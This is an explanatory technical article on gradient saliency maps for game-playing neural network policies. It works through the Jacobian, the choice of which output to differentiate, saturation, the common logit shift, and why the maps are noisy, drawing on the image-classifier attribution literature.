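# Gradient saliency maps for neural network policies, and their relation to attribution methods for image classifiers

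## How a policy's output is differentiated with respect to its observation

A gradient saliency map shows how sensitive one of a neural network's outputs is to each pixel of a particular input. The brighter a pixel is in the map, the more a slight change to that pixel would change the output. Researchers devised the method for image classifiers, which are networks that name the object in a photograph, and later applied it to networks that control game-playing agents. To make a map, one chooses an output, differentiates it with respect to every input pixel, and draws the derivatives. Each step can be done in different ways, so two maps of the same network on the same screen can look quite different.

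### Observations, policies and their outputs

In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained an agent, the deep Q-network or DQN, to play seven Atari 2600 games from the screen. The emulator produces colour frames of 210×160 pixels, 60 times a second. Mnih and colleagues converted each frame to greyscale, shrank it, and cropped it to an 84×84 square that roughly covers the playing area. The agent acts only on every few frames, and its network receives the last four processed frames stacked together. This stack is the *observation*, the input the policy receives at one time step.

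The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a single frame is not enough because it does not show velocity. A still image of Pong shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving. If the agent keeps one frame in four, the oldest of the four stacked frames is a fifth of a second older than the newest, which is enough to reveal the direction. *Learning to Play* (2026) still teaches the same four-frame input.

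A *policy* is the function that maps an observation to an action, or to probabilities over the available actions. Here it is a neural network whose weights stay fixed once training ends. In many agents the last layer gives each action a an unnormalised score z_a, its *logit*, and the *softmax* function turns these scores into probabilities:

π(a | x) = exp(z_a) / Σ_b exp(z_b)

The action with the highest logit gets the highest probability, and the probabilities add up to one.

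Some outputs estimate future reward instead. The *value estimate* V(x) estimates the reward expected from the current state, and the *Q-value* Q(x, a) estimates the reward expected from taking action a now and following the policy afterwards. The *advantage*, A(x, a) = Q(x, a) − V(x), measures how much better or worse the action is than what the policy would do on average. In Pong, just after the agent has hit the ball away, the value estimate may be high or low, but every advantage should be close to zero because no paddle movement matters much at that instant.

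A policy network's outputs depend on how it was trained. A DQN's last layer is linear, with no softmax, and outputs one Q-value per action. The agent takes the action with the highest Q-value. An actor-critic network outputs both action probabilities and a value estimate. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2017) used a network with n + 1 output units for n actions, applying a softmax to the first n and reading the value estimate from the last. So "the gradient of the policy's output" is ambiguous unless the output is specified.

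### The Jacobian and the backward pass

Write the observation as one long list of numbers x and the logits as a list z. The *Jacobian* is the matrix of all the partial derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs:

J = ∂z/∂x, with entries J_ai = ∂z_a/∂x_i

A stack of four 84×84 frames holds 4 × 84 × 84 = 28,224 numbers. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Schaul and colleagues, 2015) lists six actions for Space Invaders, so the Jacobian of a policy for that game is 6 by 28,224, or 169,344 derivatives. Its rows correspond to actions and its columns to pixels in the four frames, so each entry is the derivative of one action's output with respect to one pixel. These derivatives hold for only one observation, and the next time step has its own Jacobian.

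A gradient map is one row of this matrix, reshaped to match the screen. Greydanus and colleagues call it Jacobian saliency, the usual name in the literature on agents. The name is slightly misleading, since the map shows only one row of the Jacobian. *Object-sensitive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses the name pixel saliency for the same construction applied to a Q-value.

Backpropagation computes a row of the Jacobian exactly in a single backward pass. One could also estimate the row by changing one pixel at a time and measuring how far the logit moves, but that takes a separate run of the network for each of the 28,224 inputs. A network is a chain of layers, so by the chain rule its Jacobian is the product of the layers' Jacobians, J = J_n ··· J_2 J_1, with the layer nearest the output on the left. Multiplying J from the left by a vector u that has a 1 in position a and 0 everywhere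 else gives the row for action a. Evaluating this product from left to right turns one vector into another at each step, so backpropagation never has to form the full Jacobian.

In practice the calculation runs like this:

1. Run the network forward on the observation and store what every layer computes.
2. Put a 1 at the chosen output and a 0 at all the others.
3. Go back through the layers. At a fully connected layer, multiply by the transposed weights. At a convolutional layer, convolve with the flipped filter. At a ReLU, the function max(0, u) that sits between most layers, let the number through where the input u was positive and replace it with 0 where it was negative.
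4. Stop at the pixels. The 28,224 numbers that arrive there are the row.

The survey *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) calls the number that reaches each intermediate value its adjoint, which is the sensitivity of the chosen output to that value. The general technique is reverse-mode automatic differentiation, and *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) points out that the backpropagation used to train a network is a special case. Training requires the derivatives of an error with respect to the weights, whereas computing a saliency map means holding the weights fixed and differentiating an output with respect to the pixels.

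Each backward pass yields one row of the Jacobian because it starts from one vector. *A Review of automatic differentiation and its efficient implementation* (2018) states that a function with m outputs needs m backward passes for the full matrix, so the Space Invaders policy needs six. According to the earlier survey, each backward pass takes a constant multiple of the computation in one forward run, always below six and typically two to three. Differentiating from inputs to outputs yields one column per pass and would take 28,224 passes for the same matrix. The reverse direction uses more memory because the values from step 1 must be stored until the backward pass has used them.

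The backward pass can start from any vector u, and computing the weighted sum of rows uᵀJ takes the same amount of compute as computing a single row. If u is 1 for "left", −1 for "right" and 0 for every other action, one pass gives the gradient of the difference between the two logits. Needing so little compute is a large part of the method's appeal. Perturbation maps, which alter regions of the input and measure how much the output changes, need multiple forward passes per input, as *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes.

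### The original method for classifiers

The standard reference for gradient maps is Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. They aimed to rank the pixels of an image I₀ by their influence on the score S_c(I₀) that a classifier assigns to class c.

They began with a linear classifier, S_c(I) = w_cᵀI + b_c, where each pixel has a fixed weight. There, they argued, the magnitude of a weight defines the importance of its pixel. A deep network is far from linear, but near the image I₀ a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it with a linear function:

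S_c(I) ≈ wᵀI + b, where w = ∂S_c/∂I at I₀

The derivative w plays the role of the weights, and its magnitudes form the map. Simonyan and colleagues also interpret a large magnitude as marking a pixel where a small change has a large effect on the class score, and they expect such pixels to lie on the object. That expectation is a conjecture about trained classifiers and does not follow from the Taylor expansion.

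Even in a linear system, a pixel's importance can mean either its contribution to the score or the score's sensitivity to changes in the pixel. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out that in such a system it makes sense to treat the product of weight and pixel value, w_i·x_i, as the pixel's contribution. A pixel with a large weight and a value of 0 contributes nothing to the present score, although changing its value would change the score a lot. Simonyan and colleagues defined importance as sensitivity to change, which gradient maps have measured ever since.

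"Deep Inside Convolutional Networks" differentiates the unnormalised class score, the classifier's equivalent of a logit, rather than the softmax probability. The reason comes from another experiment in the paper, which synthesised an image to maximise one class's score. An optimiser can raise a class's probability by lowering the other classes' scores, and the experiment was meant to produce images that showed the class in question. Maximising the probability instead gave less visually prominent results. The paper also uses the unnormalised score for saliency maps, without giving a separate reason. This seems harmless for a classifier, but it deserves more thought for a policy, because the agent's choice depends on how one action's score compares with the others, and the derivative of a single score leaves that comparison out.

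The maps that made the method known came from a convolutional classifier trained on 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes. Simonyan and colleagues averaged the maps from ten cropped and mirrored versions of each image, so the published maps are somewhat smoother than a single backward pass would give.

They also tested the conjecture about object location by entering the maps in a 2013 competition for drawing boxes around objects. Pixels above the 95% quantile of the map served as examples of the object's colours, pixels below the 30% quantile served as examples of the background, and a colour-segmentation algorithm labelled the rest. The boxes were wrong for 46.4% of test images, with five guesses allowed. The winner, whose training data included the locations of objects, had an error of 29.9%, and the group's own entry from the year before, also trained on locations, had 50.0%. These results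 are decent evidence that large derivatives gather on or near the object. The evidence is indirect because the boxes also depended heavily on the segmentation step, and it concerns where the object is, which may not be what the classifier relied on.

In November 2015, Wang and colleagues applied the method to an agent whose network estimates value and advantage separately, computing saliency maps for both. In *Graying the black box* (February 2016), Zahavy, Baram and Mannor computed the Jacobian of a DQN with respect to its input and overlaid it on the game screen to find the pixels that most affect the value prediction.

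### From a row of derivatives to a picture

The backward pass delivers 28,224 signed numbers with no natural brightness. Turning them into an image takes several decisions, and each throws something away.

The output must be chosen before the backward pass. Mapping only the chosen action's logit discards the other five rows of the Jacobian, including the row for the second-ranked action. Wang and colleagues mapped the advantage of the highest-rated action at each time step, so their map switches to a different row whenever the preferred action changes. A video of these maps can therefore jump between frames even when the Jacobian barely changes. The literature is not always precise about which output is differentiated. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019), a critical survey of saliency maps for agents, describes Jacobian saliency as the Jacobian of the output logits and credits Wang and colleagues,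 who differentiated a value and an advantage. Greydanus and colleagues remark in a footnote that logits gave sharper pictures than probabilities, which is some practical evidence for preferring logits, though they were making perturbation maps.

The derivative's sign shows whether brightening a pixel raises (positive) or lowers (negative) the output. Most maps show the absolute value, which discards the sign. Smilkov and colleagues found that the right choice depends on the images. Handwritten digits in the standard dataset are always white on black, so a positive sign carries information about the class. For photographs, absolute values gave clearer pictures, possibly because a dark ball on a bright background and a bright ball on a dark one produce opposite signs for the same object. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) includes squared derivatives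 in its comparison. Squaring also discards the sign, and it distorts the proportions, so a pixel with three times the derivative of its neighbour appears nine times as strong.

A saliency map has one brightness per location, but the observation has several numbers there, one per colour channel or stacked frame. Simonyan and colleagues took the largest magnitude across the colour channels, which hides how many channels matter and which ones. The CLEVR-XAI paper found no consensus in the literature on how to merge channels. It tried ten rules and reported results for each attribution method using the rule that scored best. This favours the methods, and someone making a map of a new network has no such score for choosing a rule.

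Merging the derivatives from stacked frames into one map loses the time at which a pixel mattered. Suppose a logit depends on the brightness of a location in the newest frame minus its brightness in the frame before, a crude motion detector. The two derivatives are +1 and −1, so they sum to 0 and the location vanishes from the map. Summing their absolute values gives 2, so the location stands out, but the map doesn't show that the logit responds to change over time. Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020), in *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, warn of this cancellation when averaging signed gradients across frames. They mostly showed only the last frame of the stack, which avoids the cancellation but discards three quarters of the derivatives.

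The derivatives are then scaled for display. Dividing by the largest value in each map puts every map on the range from 0 to 1 but discards the overall size of the gradient, so a time step whose largest derivative is 0.001 looks as vivid as one whose largest is 10. Rosynski and colleagues compared this with dividing by the largest value in the whole video, using guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values during the backward pass. Scaling each frame separately made the video flash, while scaling over the whole video gave smoother transitions and left weak gradients looking weak. Under either scheme, a few pixels often have far larger derivatives than the rest, which can make the map almost entirely black. Smilkov and colleagues cap the values at the 99th percentile to prevent this, but the cap hides how extreme the top 1% are, and the output is most sensitive to those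 pixels.

The last step is to overlay the map on the game frame. Wang and colleagues put the greyscale frame in the green and blue channels of a colour image and the map in the red channel. Rosynski and colleagues laid the original frame over the gradients at 50% opacity. An overlay makes it easy to match a bright patch to a ball or a paddle, but it also makes the exact values hard to read, and the outlines of the game objects can make a scattered map look more structured than it is. Some methods also multiply the derivatives by the pixel values. This produces sharper images, but Smilkov and colleagues caution that part of the sharpness may come from the image itself. Multiplication also changes the quantity shown. Any pixel with the value 0 gets a value of 0 in the map, so if black has the value 0, a black ball on a white background is never highlighted.

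### A policy with two pixels

A matrix of 169,344 derivatives is too large to check by hand. A policy with two pixels and two actions, left and right, has only four:

z_L = 2·x1

z_R = 1 − ReLU(1 − x2)

The pixel values x1 and x2 can exceed 1 in this example. At the observation x = (0.5, 2), the left logit is 2 × 0.5 = 1. For the right logit, 1 − x2 is −1, which the ReLU maps to 0, so z_R = 1 − 0 = 1. Both logits are 1, so the softmax gives each action a probability of 0.5.

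The backward pass from z_L is immediate: the derivative is 2 for x1 and 0 for x2, which does not appear in the formula. The pass from z_R starts with a 1, picks up a factor of −1 from the minus sign, and arrives at the ReLU. The input there was negative, so the ReLU replaces the number with 0 and nothing reaches x2. The other pixel plays no part in z_R. The Jacobian at this observation is

J = [[2, 0], [0, 0]]

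with the left logit in the top row and the right logit in the bottom row. A map of the left logit shows the first pixel bright and the second dark. A map of the right logit is blank, and dividing it by its largest value would mean dividing by zero. Yet z_R does depend on x2. It rises with x2 until x2 reaches 1 and is flat from there on, and the observation sits on the flat part. The name for such a flat region is *saturation*.

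## Mathematical analysis: what the gradient of a logit measures

A derivative describes how an output behaves in the immediate neighbourhood of one input. The right logit z_R is flat around this input, so the backward pass correctly produces a blank map.

### Small changes and real ones

If each pixel i changes by a small amount δ_i, the logit of action a changes by approximately

z_a(x + δ) − z_a(x) ≈ Σ_i J_ai δ_i

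Each entry of the Jacobian is the change in one logit per unit of change in one pixel, in the limit of very small changes and with the other pixels fixed. In a network made only of linear layers and ReLUs, the linear approximation given by the Jacobian is exact until the change is large enough to switch some ReLU on or off. In the two-pixel policy, it is exact as long as x2 stays above 1 and fails below that, but the location of this boundary cannot be determined from the Jacobian.

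Changes in a game are rarely small. When the ball in Pong moves, some pixels go from white to black and others from black to white in the same frame. The first-order estimate of the effect on the logit is the sum of J_ai δ_i over all of those pixels. Terms of opposite sign can cancel, so two bright pixels in a map may together have no effect on the logit. Greydanus and colleagues also object that moving an observation along its gradient tends to produce unrealistic images. The derivative is still correct, but it can describe changes that never happen in the game, which can make the map a poor guide to how the agent reacts during play.

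If an agent always takes the highest-scoring action, a tiny change to the pixels doesn't change its action unless two actions are exactly tied, so the derivative of the action is zero almost everywhere. One can instead differentiate m = z_a − z_b, the lead of the chosen action a over the runner-up b. To first order, the smallest change to the observation that reverses the choice has length m / ‖∂m/∂x‖. A steep gradient therefore matters little when the lead is large, and a saliency map does not show the lead.

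### What would change the output, and what produced it

A gradient map shows sensitivity, although readers often take it to show contribution, the part of the present output that a pixel accounts for.

Contribution only makes sense relative to some reference value. Take 0, a black pixel. Setting x1 to 0 lowers z_L from 1 to 0, and setting x2 to 0 lowers z_R from 1 to 0. Measured this way the two pixels contribute equally to their logits, but the derivatives are 2 and 0. The difference shows up in behaviour too. With x2 at 0 the logits are 1 for left and 0 for right, so

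π_R = e⁰ / (e¹ + e⁰) ≈ 0.27

Blacking out the second pixel nearly halves the probability of moving right, from an initial 0.50, but the gradient map gives that pixel a value of exactly zero.

A dark pixel is therefore weak evidence that a policy ignores the object there. It shows that a slight change to the pixel would have almost no effect on the logit, but not what would happen if the object disappeared. Saturation seems likely when a network detects something obvious, such as a plainly visible paddle, because the useful response does not grow with the paddle's brightness. The map could then be darkest at a feature the policy relies on heavily.

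Measuring contribution is also difficult because the result depends on the choice of reference. If the reference for x2 is 1 instead of 0, the second pixel contributes nothing, because z_R is the same at 1 as at 2. Integrated gradients addresses saturation by averaging the gradient along a path from a reference input to the actual one, but its result still depends on the reference.

### From logits to probabilities

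A policy with a softmax acts on probabilities, and a probability depends on every logit. To find its gradient, start from the logarithm:

log π_a = z_a − log Σ_b exp(z_b)

Differentiating the last term gives Σ_b exp(z_b)(∂z_b/∂x) / Σ_c exp(z_c), and exp(z_b) / Σ_c exp(z_c) is just π_b. So

∂log π_a/∂x = ∂z_a/∂x − Σ_b π_b ∂z_b/∂x

The derivative of π_a is π_a times the derivative of its logarithm, which gives

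∂π_a/∂x = π_a (∂z_a/∂x − Σ_b π_b ∂z_b/∂x)

The gradient of the action's probability π_a is π_a times the difference between the gradient of the action's own logit and the probability-weighted average of the gradients of all the logits.

In the two-pixel policy, the derivative of z_R with respect to the first pixel is 0, but the derivative of the probability of moving right is

∂π_R/∂x1 = 0.5 × (0 − (0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0)) = −0.5

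Brightening the first pixel makes "right" less likely by raising the logit for "left". Recomputing the policy confirms this, since raising x1 from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers π_R from 0.500 to 0.450. Simonyan and colleagues kept this competition between scores out of their synthesised images by maximising class scores instead of probabilities. In a policy, the competition affects which action the agent chooses, but a map of z_R alone omits it.

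Since the weights π_b add up to 1, the bracket also equals Σ_b π_b (∂z_a/∂x − ∂z_b/∂x), a weighted sum of differences between rows of the Jacobian. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves the corresponding result for Grad-CAM, a related method that weights the features of a late convolutional layer by their gradients instead of taking gradients back to the pixels. The Grad-CAM map of a class probability is a probability-weighted sum of differences between the maps of single class scores, so regions that raise a rival class's score as much as the target's cancel out.

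The gradients of π_a and log π_a differ only by the factor π_a, which is the same for every pixel, so the two saliency maps are identical once each is divided by its own largest value. This probably explains why switching from probabilities to log-probabilities made a barely visible difference to Grad-CAM maps in the preliminary image-classifier tests reported in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (Lerma and Lucas, 2023). The switch did make a difference for a variant that combines gradients from many inputs, where the factor changes from one input to the next.

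Probabilities also saturate. Suppose x1 is 5 instead of 0.5, so that z_L is 10 and the policy goes left with probability 0.9999. The derivative of π_L with respect to x1 falls to about 0.00025 because the probability can barely rise any further. The derivative of the chosen action's log-probability shrinks in the same way, while the derivative of z_L − z_R is still 2. A saliency map of the probability is therefore faintest when the policy is most confident, but scaling each frame separately hides this.

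### The common logit shift

Let g(x) be any function of the observation, and add it to every logit. The probabilities become

exp(z_a + g) / Σ_b exp(z_b + g) = e^g exp(z_a) / (e^g Σ_b exp(z_b)) = π_a

Adding the same function g of the observation to every logit leaves the policy unchanged at every observation, because the factor e^g cancels in the softmax. It does change the Jacobian of the logits, by adding the gradient of g to every row.

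Adding 5·x2 to both logits of the two-pixel policy shows how much this can do. At x = (0.5, 2) both logits rise from 1 to 11 and both probabilities stay at 0.5, while the Jacobian changes from

[[2, 0], [0, 0]] to [[2, 5], [0, 5]]

The map of the left logit, which showed only the first pixel, now also shows the second, two and a half times as bright. The map of the right logit, which was blank, now shows the second pixel. An agent running the altered network would behave exactly as before. Subtracting 2·x1 from both original logits instead would make the map of the left logit blank, although x1 would still determine how likely the agent is to go left. If the screen had a third pixel that the policy did not use, adding 5·x3 to both original logits would make that pixel the brightest in either map.

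The shift does not change the gradients of log-probabilities. It adds ∂g/∂x to the first term of the formula above and Σ_b π_b ∂g/∂x to the second, and these are equal because the probabilities add up to 1. The gradient of a logit difference is also unchanged, because g cancels in the subtraction. For the altered policy, the left row minus the right row is (2, 5) − (0, 5) = (2, 0), the same as before the alteration.

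Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, did this to a full-sized image classifier, VGG19. They summed the activations at the top-left position of the last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10 and added the result to every class score, which left the class probabilities unchanged. Grad-CAM maps of the class scores then highlighted the top-left corner, whether the target was a football, a maze or a dog, while maps of the probabilities did not change. Lerma and Lucas also point out that further training would not repair the network, because the training loss depends only on the probabilities and so has a derivative of zero with respect to the shift.

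The same reasoning applies to unmodified networks. The derivative of log π_a with respect to the logits is 1 − π_a for action a and −π_b for every other action b, and these derivatives sum to 0. When plain gradient descent updates the last layer's weights through a log-probability, the updates therefore sum to 0 over the actions. The sum of the weights over the actions keeps its random initial value, unless something else such as weight decay shrinks it. The part that all logits share then applies random weights to trained features. This may be a bigger problem for policies than for classifiers, because the average of six independent random weights, one per action, has about 41% of the spread of a single weight, while the average of 1,000, one per class, has about 3%. The argument applies better to the start of training than to the end, when the differences between actions may have grown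 far larger than the shared part. The VGG19 demonstration does not measure the shift in an ordinary network.

### Why maps of logits look sensible anyway

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) gave the standard statement of the problem before the VGG19 demonstration. In *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, they proved that a common shift of the logits can give a logit's gradient any structure without changing the classifier's loss or the gradient of that loss. They concluded that a single logit's gradient means nothing on its own, which left unexplained why published maps so often trace the object in the photograph.

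Their proposed answer treats the classifier as an unintended model of what images look like. Read exp(z_c(x)), up to a normalising constant, as the joint probability density of image x and class c. Bayes' rule then gives back the ordinary softmax as the probability of the class given the image, so the reading is consistent with everything the classifier does. If all classes are equally common, the gradient of the logit is

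∂z_c/∂x = ∂log p(x | c)/∂x

If each logit is read as the log of an unnormalized class density, the gradient of the logit for class c points in the direction in which the image becomes more typical of that class. Adding the same function g of the image to every logit multiplies every class's density by e^g. This changes which images are typical under the model but does not change the classification. Srinivas and Fleuret conjectured that gradient maps look meaningful when this implicit density resembles the real distribution of images.

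They tested the idea by training an 18-layer network in four ways on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The first was standard training. The second added score matching, a penalty that pulls the gradients of the logits towards those of the real data's log-density. The third added anti-score-matching, which pushes the implicit density away from the data, and the fourth penalised the size of the gradient. To judge the implicit densities, they synthesised images by gradient ascent on a class's logit and had a separately trained classifier label them.

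| Training | Accuracy on test photographs | Synthesised images labelled as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Gradient-size penalty | 76.60% | 80.07% |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |

The quality of the maps matched the ordering in the last column. Srinivas and Fleuret replaced the pixels that each map ranked lowest with the image's mean value and measured how well the network still classified the image. Maps from the score-matched and gradient-penalised networks best identified dispensable pixels, while maps from the anti-score-matched network did worst and looked noisiest. Yet the anti-score-matched network was a better classifier than the score-matched one. A second set of experiments on CIFAR-10 gave the same ordering.

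That is good evidence that the look of a logit map need not reflect how well the network performs its task. It is weaker evidence for the density explanation, because both penalties that improved the maps also restrain the gradients, so smoothness and density changed together. The plain gradient penalty has no density objective, yet it produced more recognisable images than score matching, which Srinivas and Fleuret call surprising. The standard network also assigned higher density to noisy images than to real ones, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that its maps look sensible because its density fits the data. Srinivas and Fleuret leave open why ordinary training should produce such a fit.

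Srinivas and Fleuret used the maps from all four networks to choose pixels to remove from the standard network's input. Surprisingly, maps from the score-matched and gradient-penalised networks predicted the standard network's behaviour better than its own map did. Perhaps any map that highlights the object scores well on this test, whichever network it came from, so the result affects how other tests should be read. Srinivas and Fleuret also warn against scoring such tests by the change in a logit, because that change again measures the implicit density. They recommend using probabilities or accuracy instead.

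They advise practitioners to avoid tools based on logit gradients, or else to apply them only to networks trained with one of the two helpful penalties. For a policy, the second option means training a new agent and explaining that one instead of the original. The density interpretation formally applies to policies too. A bright pixel in a map of the "left" logit might mark what is typical of screens on which the agent goes left, which need not be what makes it go left.

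Later work mostly accepts the algebra but disagrees about whether to use logits or probabilities. Lerma and Lucas, in the first of their two papers, favour probabilities in general. They show that when the prediction is correct, the gradient of the predicted class's probability captures a pixel's whole effect on the training loss, whereas recovering that effect from logits requires the gradients of all of them. They make an exception for methods prone to vanishing gradients, such as Grad-CAM, which may do better with logits. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports that the literature still lacks a clear convention. In its tests, the scores of gradient-based methods fluctuated significantly between the two choices, and logits gave better localisation. Better localisation does not settle which to use, because under the density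 argument a logit map could find the object without showing what the classifier used.

Log-probabilities and logit differences remove only the common shift. Two networks that behave almost identically can still have very different gradients. Srinivas and Fleuret illustrate this by adding a fine ripple, ε·sin(m·x), to the loss. With ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000, the ripple never changes the loss by more than 0.001, but it can change the derivative with respect to a pixel by 10. This is part of why the maps are noisy.

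### Q-networks

Training fits each of a DQN's Q-values to the reward just received plus a discounted estimate of future reward. Adding g(x) to every Q-value doesn't change which action the agent chooses, but it makes the predictions wrong. If the two logits in the example were Q-values, adding 5·x2 would raise the predicted reward from 1 to 11 for both actions, and training would push it back down.

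So the common part of the Q-values is no accident of initialisation. It is the network's estimate of how good the state is. From the definition of the advantage,

∂Q(x, a)/∂x = ∂V(x)/∂x + ∂A(x, a)/∂x

and a map of a Q-value mixes pixels that affect the worth of the state with pixels that affect the preference for the action. Only the second kind can change what the agent does. For an agent that always takes the best action the problem is sharper still. Its value estimate is by definition the highest Q-value, so a map of the chosen action's Q-value is a map of the state's value and nothing more.

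In practice, a state's value can be much larger than the difference between its actions' Q-values. Wang and colleagues report that in the game Seaquest, a trained network's Q-values for the best and second-best actions differed by about 0.04 on average, while the average state value was about 15. These figures describe outputs, not gradients, but if the gradients have a similar ratio, the pixels that decide between two actions will be invisible in a map of either Q-value.

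A chess position in *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this confusion. Stockfish, playing White, traps Black's rook and queen with a bishop move, and White's own queen plays no part in the tactic. Removing White's queen lowers the expected reward of every move, so earlier methods, which measured the change in a value or a Q-value, marked it as important. *Causal Explanation for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a similar example from farming, where pests reduce the expected crop but don't affect how much water to give it. Puri and colleagues remove the part of the change that is common to all moves by passing the Q-values through a softmax before measuring the change. Their maps use perturbations, but the algebra is the same as on the previous pages and also applies to gradients.

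Puri and colleagues' method also discounts any piece whose removal mainly alters the rewards of other moves. In the same position, removing a black pawn would improve a different bishop move and leave the chosen one unaffected, so the method counts the pawn as irrelevant. That seems debatable, because if the question is why the program preferred one move to another, a pawn that makes the other move worse is part of the answer. A logit difference or a log-probability would show the pawn's effect. Forty chess players solved 72.41% of puzzles with maps from the full method, against 56.67% with no map, so the narrower maps helped people find the right move, which is a different task from learning what the program's choice depended on.

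Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, note that researchers often ignore the double meaning of a DQN's outputs, which reflect both the value of the state and the choice of action. They tested five kinds of perturbation map on 1,000 states from each of four Atari games by uncovering pixels, starting with those marked as most important, and measuring how fast an output recovered. The methods performed considerably differently when the output was the Q-value than when it was the advantage. A map can therefore be much more faithful to a DQN's estimate of the state than to its choice of action.

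Differentiating the advantage sounds like the cure, but the definition needs care. For an agent that always takes the best action, the advantage of that action is zero at every observation, and its map is blank. The network of Wang and colleagues sidesteps this by subtracting the mean over actions:

Q(x, a) = V(x) + A(x, a) − (1/n) Σ_b A(x, b)

Here n is the number of actions. Adding a common shift g(x) to every A(x, b) leaves Q unchanged, because the subtracted mean rises by the same amount. If Wang and colleagues differentiated the advantage output before the subtraction, as their notation suggests, their advantage maps are open to the same objection as maps of logits. Differentiating the output minus the mean avoids this objection, as does differentiating the difference between two Q-values, in which the state's value cancels.

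*Causal Explanation for Reinforcement Learning* recommends measuring effects on the action by default and using the Q-value as a supplement. A discrete action often stays the same when a pixel changes, so the pixel gets an importance of zero even though it affected the scores. A difference between Q-values captures such effects without including the value of the state.

### What a map of one decision leaves out

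So far the policy has been a function of the current observation alone. A *recurrent* policy also has a memory, a list of numbers h that it updates at every step from the new observation and the previous memory. The usual saliency map differentiates the output at time t with respect to the observation at time t and treats the incoming memory as a constant, so it does not show how earlier frames affect the output through the memory.

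Greydanus and colleagues used this kind of agent, with a 256-unit memory, and made their maps by altering only the current frame. In a preliminary test of the memory, they reduced its values by 1% and measured how much the policy changed. In Pong and Breakout, it changed most just before the ball reached the paddle. They caution that the policy may be sensitive to any disturbance at such a moment, so the result does not show that the agent was using its memory more.

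Backpropagation can continue through the memory into earlier observations, which requires storing the intermediate values of every step. Wang, He and colleagues did this for seven memory designs on ten small games in *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade* (2025). For each past frame, they added up the sizes of the gradients of the final Q-values and divided by the total over the episode to get the frame's share of the influence. Each game had a version in which the current screen contains everything the agent needs, so earlier frames should have no share. In that version, frames from the first two-thirds of the episode still had a substantial share in every game and with every design.

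Large gradients with respect to old frames might have been harmless, or might have reflected only the value of the state, so the group tested their effect by intervention. They added noise to one past frame and, separately, shuffled the first few frames of an episode, then measured the Q-values after subtracting their mean over the actions. The differences between the actions' Q-values and the chosen action could both change long afterwards. For these agents, a saliency map of the current frame omits influences that can change the decision, including some from frames that should not matter.

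Even a policy without memory receives some history through its stack of frames. With a stack of four, each new frame appears in four successive observations and so directly affects four decisions. A saliency map for one decision shows the frame's effect on only that one.

The gradient of a logit also does not measure the consequences of an action. Suppose brightening a pixel lowers the probability of moving towards the ball by 0.02. The effect is negligible at one time step, but if the pixel stays bright for 50 steps, the agent makes one fewer such move on average, which may be enough to lose the point. Conversely, a pixel with a large effect on the action just after the agent has hit the ball may have no effect on who wins the point. Huber and colleagues note more generally that an agent's decisions belong to an overarching policy and may depend on delayed rewards that the current state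 does not reveal. The gradient of a value or Q-value measures only how a pixel changes the network's *estimate* of future reward, which may differ from the reward the agent would receive if the pixel really changed.

### Which output to differentiate

The logit difference, or the difference between two Q-values for a DQN, is usually the best target for explaining why an agent chose one action over another. The gradient of this difference is unaffected by a shift common to all actions, does not shrink just because the policy is confident, and takes one backward pass to compute. It requires naming one alternative action, which is awkward when several actions are close. The log-probability suits that case because it weighs each alternative by its probability. Every target in the table is affected by saturation inside the network and leaves out memory and later steps.

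| Output | Question its gradient answers | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Logit, z_a | Which pixels would change this action's score? | A common logit shift can add or erase any pattern without changing the policy |
| Log-probability, log π_a | Which pixels would make this action more or less likely, given all the alternatives? | Fades as the action's probability approaches 1 |
| Logit difference, z_a − z_b | Which pixels would tip the balance between these two actions? | Leaves out every third action |
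| Value, V(x) | Which pixels would change the reward the network expects from this state? | Does not concern the choice of action |
| Q-value, Q(x, a) | Which pixels would change the reward the network expects after this action? | Mixes the worth of the state with the preference for the action |
| Advantage, A(x, a) | Which pixels would change how much better this action is than the policy's average? | Zero by definition for the best action of an agent that always takes it; a raw advantage output is open to a common shift |

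## Mathematical analysis: why gradient maps are noisy and unstable

Choosing a suitable output to differentiate does not remove fine ripples like the one Srinivas and Fleuret added to a loss. A function of a single number shows how misleading such a ripple can make the gradient:

f(x) = x + 0.01·sin(1000x)

Plotted from 0 to 1, f looks like a straight line of slope 1, because the ripple never moves its value by more than 0.01. Its derivative is

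f′(x) = 1 + 10·cos(1000x)

which swings between −9 and 11 and completes a cycle whenever x moves by about 0.006. At 47% of points the derivative is negative, although any increase in x of more than 0.02 raises f.

If a network trained to learn the line x learns f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x) instead, its mean squared error is only about 0.00005, so training on output values does almost nothing to remove the ripple. Differentiation, however, multiplies the ripple's height by its frequency, from 0.01 to 10, so the derivative of f swings between −9 and 11. Raising x by 0.1 and dividing the change in f by 0.1 always gives a value between 0.8 and 1.2. The derivative is correct at every point, but it doesn't show how f responds to a noticeable change in x.

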